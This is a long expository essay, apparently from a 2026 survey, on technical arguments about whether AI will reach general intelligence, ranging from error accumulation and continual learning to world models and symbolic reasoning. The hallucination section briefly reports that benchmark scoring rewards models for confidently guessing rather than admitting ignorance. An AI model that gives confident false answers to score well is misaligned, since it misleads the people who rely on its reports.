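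The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and complete freelance projects. Not every discovery depended on Lean, since Anthropic had the 3SUM result checked in Lean only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper.

Results are much easier to trust when they can be checked. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that researchers have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them. Models evidently still produce convincing but wrong proofs, even in mathematics. Such errors could go unnoticed for years in a field with no automatic checker. Models lag behind on hard-to-grade work but are improving, which suggests that some of the ability carries over. Williams nonetheless thinks AI could solve the hardest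 mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

### Whether small errors add up

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce one token after another. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task, and 0.004% over 1,000 tokens.

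The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a system checks each step, catches 90% of its errors, and redoes those steps. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Models used to be poor at catching their own errors. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% when it reviewed its answers without outside feedback. Reinforcement learning changed this. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero began to re-examine its steps during training without being given examples of this. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, though not all of the gain came from checking.

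LeCun's formula was partly right for agents. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. But that chance has fallen quickly. If it is constant within a task, GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies a 26% chance of failure for each hour the task would take a person. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, which recent models may have reached, implies a 1.7% chance.

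Outside checks can reduce errors much further. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in 2025, which took 1,048,575 moves without a single mistake. They supplied the strategy, gave the model one move at a time, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the wrong answer wins with a probability of at most

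1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

If the model gets a step right 99% of the time and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at that step is about one in 96 million, so the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be effectively zero. Voting needs a task that people can divide into small steps with definite answers, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

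### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Kalai's team proved that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of them wrong when asked.

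Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
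|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly better by the usual measure, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Kalai's team proposes that benchmarks specify a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. If t is one half, each error loses one point, and over 100 questions o4-mini's total becomes −51 and the other model's becomes −4.

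A system that answers only from a reliable database and otherwise declines will never hallucinate, so hallucination is not a limit in principle. In practice, it is hard to keep errors rare while still answering most questions. In OpenAI's tests with web search enabled, 4.8% of GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT questions contained at least one major factual error when it reasoned first, down from 22% for o3. At GPT-5's rate, someone who relied on 20 answers a day would run into a major error about once a day. These figures are from August 2025, and current models may do better.

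## Learning on the job, learning from little data and understanding the physical world

A new employee who gets a fact wrong usually needs only one correction. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but it will repeat the mistake in the next one unless software has saved the correction. Critics argue that AGI needs lasting learning and that neural networks lack it. They also object that networks need far more examples than people do, and that language models learn about the physical world mainly from text.

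### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended. Developers can train a finished network further, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, arises because a network stores many things in the same parameters, so a change that improves one answer also alters others.

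A network with only two parameters, v and w, can show how learning one fact can make a network forget another. It multiplies its first input by v and its second by w, then adds the results. It should answer 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. If it learns the first fact with v and w both at 0.5, training on the second fact then lowers v to 0 but leaves w unchanged, because w is multiplied by 0 and doesn't contribute to the error. The network now gets the second fact right but answers 0.5 to the first. Setting v to 0 and w to 1 would satisfy both, and training on the two facts in alternation would find those values. Pretraining largely avoids this kind of forgetting by mixing all its material together.

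*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several classic remedies. Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Other methods give each task its own parameters, or allow only updates that leave earlier answers unchanged. In the example, training under that last restriction would lower v and raise w by equal amounts, which leads to the right solution.

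Continual learning is harder in large models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When training repeated each fact in the same words, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when the fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient grading. Steering each update away from the directions of earlier ones made no clear difference.

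The model retained traces of the facts it had forgotten. When it failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the boost that training had given to the log-probability of the sentence stating that fact. Hou and colleagues likewise cite evidence that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, so part of the problem may be that models fail to retrieve knowledge they still have.

### Whether a model can learn a job

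The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put continual learning at the centre of the debate in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to help with tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, but the models did not improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and passing written notes on the mistakes to the next student, which would teach nobody to play. He gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do by 2032, and a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay put human-level continual learning another 5 to 10 years away.

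The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Much of what an office worker learns, such as which client hates phone calls, fits in a note. A harness can store such notes or keep the whole history in the model's context, without changing the model's parameters. Text in the context is easy to correct or delete, but the model has to process it again for each use. Summaries are shorter but lose details. Patel saw Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because its summary had left out the reason for the change. The model doesn't have to reread knowledge stored in its parameters, but adding new knowledge there risks making it forget what it learned before.

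Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing when something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought that AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and AI was improving at both. He also thought models failed at many tasks for other reasons, because at the time they could not match what a software engineer could do in three hours, which is too short for on-the-job learning to matter much.

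Companies were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using Excel. Patel later argued, in remarks reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But the training can be worthwhile in either case, because a company that trains one model to use Excel can run millions of copies with the same skill. Patel's argument is hardest to answer for knowledge that only one employer has, because this training doesn't help with it.

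Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI was impossible without continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability definition requires it, since long-term memory storage makes up a tenth of the score. Under definitions based on the work a system can do, whether AGI needs continual learning depends on how well notes and long contexts can replace it.

### How much models learn from experience

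Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this by running each system with and without memory of earlier problems. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the tables get new names. The benchmark measures

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

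The best system simply kept the full history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context, and it gained 25.4% of the points available above its score without memory. For comparison, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Purpose-built memory systems often did worse. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history produced a gain of 20.1% and cost $18 a run, while a system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% and cost $63. Models often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback.

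*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that a system must pass in order. Later levels draw on experience from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. A system with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would get similar results, passing 47% of the levels and finishing 25% of the tasks. The totals therefore show no sign that the system improves as it goes, although some learning could be hidden if the later levels are harder.

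Results from a board game are more encouraging. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play a little-known wilderness game ten times, taking notes, and counts the better score from the last two games. To isolate learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score the same model gets when it plays only two games. In July 2026, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting reached five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

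This is rapid improvement at learning from notes, but only over a short period of practice. Epoch AI stopped running an 18-game version in September because the extra games added little. An employee keeps improving for months, and none of these tests lasts nearly that long.

### Models that change their own parameters

Researchers have also tried to make learning last by changing the network itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writing that most improves the model's answers when it can no longer see the passage. This raised accuracy from 32.7% to 47.0%, while training on the passage alone raised it to only 33.5%. But when passages arrived one after another, the model gradually got worse at the earlier ones. The method is also slow, because evaluating each new training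 text means retraining and testing the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

*Nested Learning* (2025) changes the design of the network. Its Hope model has blocks of parameters that update at different speeds, so a fact that a fast block has overwritten may survive in a slower one. In one test, models learned two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model translated much worse than when it learned either language alone, while the version of Hope with the most memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's single-language results. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

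Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge as a network learns new things, "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He points to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that this method keeps a network able to learn new tasks, while ordinary networks gradually lose that ability. Sutton's claim goes further than that experiment, because retaining old knowledge is a different problem from staying able to learn.

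A company with a working method for updating a released model might still hesitate to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is losing certification, rather than the computing time required. Safety reviews, benchmark reports and customers' own tests all apply to one fixed set of parameters, so their results may no longer hold once the parameters change.

### How many words a child hears

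Data efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for small language models, estimate from recordings in homes that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is at least 270,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

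Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, AI will struggle wherever examples are scarce. Few recordings exist of psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations, for example, and new situations have no records.

One reply is that evolution did part of the child's training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, so it is too small to contain anything like a training set, but it could supply a very good learning procedure. That would explain how a child learns from so little data. The child's advantage would still be real, and it would mean that much more efficient learning is possible.

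LeCun replies that children also learn by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That is 115 trillion bytes, about as much as Qwen3's training text, assuming three bytes per token. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

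Experiments suggest that models can learn some things from far less data than they usually get. The BabyLM competition limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that on the competition's tests, which concentrate on grammar and language understanding, the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A year later, the organisers found that entries trained with more compute scored much better, so compute can partly replace data. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture 62% of the time. None of these models comes close to a 13-year-old's range of knowledge.

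Models also learn much faster within a context than they do in pretraining. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same materials. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar ARC games is a more recent example. A company can accept an extremely inefficient pretraining run if the resulting model picks up each new task quickly, so AGI defined by the work it can do need not learn as efficiently as a child at every stage. It must still learn efficiently enough to handle the rare or private parts of a job, and the modest gains on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that models can't do this yet.

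### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including what would happen if the system took a particular action. LeCun argues that language models cannot learn a good one from text, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. He wants networks to learn by predicting an abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel of a video, since a network predicting pixels would waste effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

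His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second encoder turns the hidden part into another list. A predictor estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual list. Training could eliminate that difference by making the encoders produce the same numbers for every video, but those numbers would then carry no information about the video. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first instead of training it directly.

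The best-known result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues described in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, it predicted the results of possible actions and chose those that led closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories not included in its training, robot arms picked up an object and put it elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning took 16 seconds per action, against about four minutes for a rival model that generated video. The tasks were simple, but the small amount of robot data supports LeCun's view that watching the world can replace much of the hands-on practice.

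More recent work adds continual learning to world models. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method by Ying Wang, LeCun and colleagues that lets a world model adjust during planning, for instance when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

LeCun's stronger claims about text have not held up well. In 2022, he said that no text-trained model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Models have done worse at judging physics from video, however. In Meta's 2025 IntPhys 2 test, they had to judge whether events in videos were physically possible. They did about as well as guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

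### Robots and driverless cars

Robots are learning to cope with unfamiliar places. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. After training in about 100 homes, its system did nearly as well in a new home as a system trained in that home, though it still made many mistakes. Physical Intelligence built the system on a model trained on images and text, so useful robots can be built without LeCun's approach.

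Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The cars give more than half a million rides a week. But in November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

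A system can drive more safely than people even if it learns far less efficiently than a teenager, provided its makers collect enough data and choose where it operates. But the freeway incidents involved the kind of unusual situation in which critics expect such systems to fail. Human drivers also enter closed roads, so a few cases cannot show whether people or these systems handle surprises better.

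AGI defined by non-physical work, as in LEAP's test, does not strictly require driving or lifting, though HLMI includes physical tasks. LeCun would answer that all planning requires a world model, but AI has produced major proofs in mathematics without a body, and Astra wrote out the rules of ARC's games for itself and planned with them. Some office work does depend on physical understanding, such as judging from photographs whether a scaffold is safe, so a model that understands scenes poorly could fail LEAP's test even though the test involves no physical tasks.

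### Bouchard's case against AGI by 2032

The writer Yarrow Bouchard combines these objections into one of the strongest sceptical positions. In late 2025, Bouchard put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, using a demanding definition that requires AGI to learn at least as efficiently as a human.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's count, it needed 60,000 years of play against itself, more than 2,500 times what a professional could have played in a lifetime. Some top players suspected that it stopped rising in the rankings because opponents who played it repeatedly learned its weaknesses, while it learned nothing about them. On this view, a skill that cannot adapt barely counts as a skill, because real work keeps changing.

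More data and compute won't make up for this inefficiency, Bouchard argues, for five reasons:

1. Reinforcement learning is running into physical limits. Bouchard cites Toby Ord's estimate that scaling it up by as much again would take five times the world's electricity.
2. Models cannot learn from video as they do from text.
3. Many skills have no large datasets.
4. Real work requires adapting to change from very few examples.
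5. Models generalise so poorly that they had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any field.

The 3SUM algorithm is enough to disprove the fifth reason, and the year's other mathematical results make the algorithm hard to dismiss as a fluke. The fourth reason is now weaker, because models adapt quickly within a game or a long session, though they usually don't keep what they learn. Pretraining also began to improve quickly again in 2026, so even a firm limit on reinforcement learning would not stop all progress. Bouchard's point about video looks too strong after V-JEPA 2, but models still learn much less from video than from text. The argument that data is scarce for private, rare or changing work has held up best.

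The probability is harder to defend than the reasons behind it. Suppose any one of the five obstacles would prevent AGI by 2032, and each had a one in four chance of not mattering. If the obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them mattered would be about one in 1,000. But a better way to learn from few examples could remove the last three together, which would raise the chance to about one in 64. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much Bouchard's confidence depends on the obstacles being independent.

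Bouchard's forecast is also much more likely to be right under Bouchard's definition than under LEAP's. No published result from 2026 shows a network learning everything from as little data as a person. A system that was trained inefficiently could still meet LEAP's test if it learned quickly enough from its context to do the work.

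## Symbolic approaches and their barriers

A symbolic system stores what it knows as explicit statements and draws conclusions by applying rules to them. The ambition behind this approach, set out in McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), was a program that would choose its actions by using formal logic to work out which strategy would reach its goal. Symbolic programs can sometimes learn a rule from a single example, according to Cropper and Dumančić's *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2020), whereas neural networks usually need many.

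### Deduction forwards and backwards

Here are four facts about a family, written in the style of a simple logic language called Datalog:

```
sister(Ann, Ben)     Ann is Ben's sister
parent(Ben, Cal)     Ben is Cal's parent
parent(Eve, Cal)     Eve is Cal's parent
parent(Ann, Fay)     Ann is Fay's parent
```

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, gives this rule for aunts:

aunt(x, z) ← sister(x, y), parent(y, z)

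The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is z's parent. In forward chaining, the program applies its rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. Here both conditions hold when x is Ann, y is Ben and z is Cal, so the program adds the fact that Ann is Cal's aunt. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether Ann is Cal's aunt, and looks for a rule that would answer it and facts that satisfy its conditions. Either way, the program can list every step it took, and the conclusion must be true if the facts and rules are.

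Inductive logic programming runs deduction backwards to learn the rules. Suppose the program has the four facts but no rule for aunts. It is given three examples: Ann is Cal's aunt, Eve is not Cal's aunt, and Ann is not Fay's aunt. The program searches for facts that link Ann to Cal and finds that Ann is the sister of Ben, Cal's parent. Replacing each name with a variable turns this link into the general rule. The negative examples show that the rule needs both conditions, because without the parent condition Ann would be everyone's aunt, including Fay's, and without the sister condition Eve would be Cal's aunt.

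One positive example was enough because the facts already used the right relations, but some programs can invent a missing relation. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), a program had to define "uncle" from facts about fathers, mothers and brothers. To do so, it invented a relation equivalent to "parent".

These methods have had real successes. Cropper and Dumančić describe the Robot Scientist, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then devised and ran experiments to test them. They call it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

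### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

A program can reason about families with a few dozen rules, but reasoning about everyday life takes a vast number. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write these rules down in a system called Cyc. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough common sense.

His staff found missing knowledge by studying ordinary sentences. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", they know it refers to the barn. Cyc therefore needed to know that animals have heads and barns have roofs. The staff made each rule as general as they could. Stating separately that moose aren't mice, and so on for 10,000 kinds of living things, would have taken about 100 million rules. Instead, they wrote one rule telling Cyc to assume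 that two groups in the biological classification don't overlap unless one contains the other.

Building Cyc still took an enormous amount of work. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million handmade rules after 100 person-years. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, reported tens of millions after 2,000 person-years. If that total was 30 million, the figure in Liu's *Cyc*, average output rose only from about 10,000 rules per person-year to about 15,000, even though Cyc's own software had begun to help. Larger teams generally got less done because their work was less coherent.

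Cyc could draw sensible conclusions about everyday life. If told that a person saw their daughter take her first step, it could infer that the person was smiling, using rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". But such rules have exceptions. If six of them each hold 95% of the time and fail independently, a conclusion that needs all six is only about 74% certain. Long chains of reasoning are therefore risky for symbolic systems too, unless the rules are exact.

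In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced Cyc's move into commercial use. In an obituary for the project, Liu puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus's more favourable view that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense. Both views could be right, since Cyc held a great deal of common sense but never began to learn the rest for itself.

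The need to write knowledge by hand is a practical limit, because no theorem rules out completing the task. Language models have greatly reduced this need, since they learn much of the same common sense from text and can write formal statements themselves.

### Why search explodes

A program that learns rules has to search for them. Suppose it describes patients by 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they smoke, and looks for a rule that predicts a disease. A rule can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. Testing a million a second would take six and a half years, and with ten more attributes it would take about 385,000 years. A theory may also combine several rules, which makes the number of possibilities far larger.

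Programs avoid most of this work by ruling out many candidates at once. If a rule misses a patient it should cover, adding conditions can't help, so the program can skip every stricter version. If a rule covers a patient it should exclude, every looser version will too, so the program can skip those as well. *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (2022) describes a program that works out some restrictions before it starts searching. For example, no number is both odd and even, so the program can discard any rule that requires both. If the 30 attributes were 15 pairs of opposites, this would leave only 3¹⁵ distinct rules, or about 14 million.

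Deduction has the same problem, because each conclusion can combine with others to produce more. Cyc's designers chose a logic that could express what one person believes another wants, which made general-purpose reasoning extremely slow. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team turned it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stored chains of locations in advance, so Cyc could derive in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way.

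Part of this barrier is theoretical. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide in every case whether one statement follows from others in a sufficiently expressive logic. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, and AGI only has to match people. The practical difficulty is finding useful conclusions quickly, and neural networks have eased it by learning which steps are worth trying.

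### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes found a different difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. Suppose there are two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a chair blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules don't imply that the chair is still blue, because neither specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

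The obvious remedy is to add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 rules.

A better remedy is to assume that things stay the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If we learn that someone moved the chair into a pot of paint, we should no longer conclude that its color stayed the same. Researchers developed logics that allow exceptions, but the early ones gave strange results. In a well-known example, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. The logic allowed the expected outcome, in which the person dies, but it also allowed the gun to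 become unloaded during the wait and the person to survive, because each outcome includes one exception to the assumption that things stay the same.

Raymond Reiter later found a compact solution for many cases, with one rule per property. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action didn't paint it another colour. The robot then needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. The encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

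Philosophers consider a wider version of the problem unsolved. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it must update its beliefs about the position of the cup and any spoon in it, but not the teapot. Checking every belief after every movement would take too long, so the robot has to pick out the relevant ones. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant. Hubert Dreyfus added that rules about relevance depend on context, so the robot would need further rules to recognise the context, and so on without end.

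Dreyfus's regress is a serious objection to systems that depend on written rules of relevance, but a much weaker one to computers in general. Language models usually answer correctly that the spoon moves with the cup, although nobody gave them a rule for deciding when spoons matter. They still miss relevant details, as people do, so they have eased this barrier without removing it.

### What connects a symbol to the world

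The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* that a symbolic program would work just as well if its programmers replaced "cat" with g0537 and "mammal" with g0083. It would still conclude that a particular g0537 is a g0083. The words mean something to the people who read them, but the program only checks whether two symbols are the same.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to the senses. A neural network would learn to recognise horses and stripes, and the system could then combine the symbols for them to define "zebra" and recognise one at first sight.

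If Harnad is right, grounding is a limit in principle, but only for systems that have only symbols. Cameras and neural networks connect symbols to the things they refer to, in the way he proposed. People can also supply this connection. As Brooks notes, the users of a search engine choose the words and interpret the results, so the program never has to connect "cat" to a cat.

Language models raise the question again, because they learn largely from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of them, particularly those trained on human feedback, already have the causal and historical links to the world that meaning requires. They hold that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such links. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests a related route, in which people leave patterns in text when they use words to refer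 to things, and training turns those patterns into stable relations between numbers in the model.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that models might have been just as successful without such grounding. That would be a problem for a theory of meaning, but it would make grounding less of a barrier to AGI defined by the work it can do. Under that definition, poor grounding matters only if it causes mistakes, such as misjudging whether events in a video are physically possible.

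### Neural networks that propose and programs that check

Domingos points out in *Should AI research be paused?* that solving a hard problem can take exponentially more work than checking a solution. Hybrid systems use this difference by having a neural network propose steps and a symbolic program check them. Checking each step stops errors from adding up over a long proof. If the network gets each step right 90% of the time and tries again whenever the checker rejects one, a 100-step proof takes about 111 attempted steps on average. Real proofs are harder because a step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

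Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a symbolic engine with a language model to solve olympiad geometry problems. The engine deduced everything it could from the diagram. If that didn't produce a proof, the language model suggested adding a point or line, and the engine ran again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems, while the best earlier program solved 10.

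AlphaProof, from later that year, covered more of mathematics by writing its proofs in Lean. Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

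In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems, with its proofs checked by the program Lean. A checker was therefore not essential for problems of that difficulty. It matters much more for the results of 2026, when AI produced proofs too long for people to check by reading.

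Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative, so someone who forgets this could prove a different theorem from the one they had in mind. People still need to check the statement, though it may be only a page long even when the proof is millions of lines. These hybrids are also limited to questions that someone can state formally.

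### Tensor Logic

In most hybrids, the neural and symbolic parts are separate programs. Domingos proposes Tensor Logic, a single language for both. It is based on the observation that applying a logical rule is almost the same calculation as multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does.

In the family example, let S be a table with a 1 wherever the first person is the second person's sister and a 0 everywhere else. Let P be the same kind of table for parents. The table of aunts is then

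A(x, z) = H( Σ S(x, y) × P(y, z) ),

where the sum runs over every person y, and H turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. For Ann and Cal, Ben contributes 1 × 1 = 1, because Ann is his sister and he is Cal's parent. Eve contributes 0 × 1 = 0, because Ann isn't her sister. The total is 1, so Ann is Cal's aunt. If the tables contain other numbers besides 0 and 1, and a smooth function replaces H, the same equation becomes a layer of a neural network, which a program can train by backpropagation.

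Domingos also represents each object by a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar objects. A setting called temperature controls how much the similarity counts. At zero, the program makes only strict deductions. At higher settings, a fact about horses lends some support to the same claim about donkeys. Domingos argues that a low temperature prevents hallucinations, but false facts would still lead to false conclusions.

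Storing facts this way also introduces error. Suppose a program adds up the lists for N objects, each D numbers long, and then tests whether a particular object is among them. The result should be 1 for yes and 0 for no, but it is typically off by about √(N/D). For 100 objects and lists of 10,000 numbers, the error is 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.5 works well. For 10,000 objects and lists of the same length, the error is 1, which makes the test useless unless the lists are made longer.

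It is too early to tell whether the language will be useful at scale. Domingos left fast graphics-chip code and a wide range of applications as next steps. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) provided the first open-source version, but tested only the simple kind of logic in the family example. Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues propose another system based on tables of numbers in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026), but still call uniting the two approaches "a central open challenge". Domingos said in 2023 that even a hybrid of all five approaches would fall short of AGI. His reason was that people can recognise many breeds of dog after seeing a couple of pictures of one, and no approach had a clear way to match that.

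### Marcus, Sutton and the "Bitter Lesson"

Researchers disagree about what the success of hybrids shows. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine language models with formal reasoning. Marcus now sees recent progress as vindication, because leading models write symbolic programs and use proof checkers.

Rich Sutton made the opposing case in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. He argued that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use more compute eventually overtook those systems. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and Cyc fits the pattern well.

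Sutton and Marcus disagree less than they appear to. Sutton recommends learning and search, and search has been part of symbolic AI from the start. He objects to people supplying the knowledge. Marcus mainly argues that a capable system must manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, wherever the rules come from.

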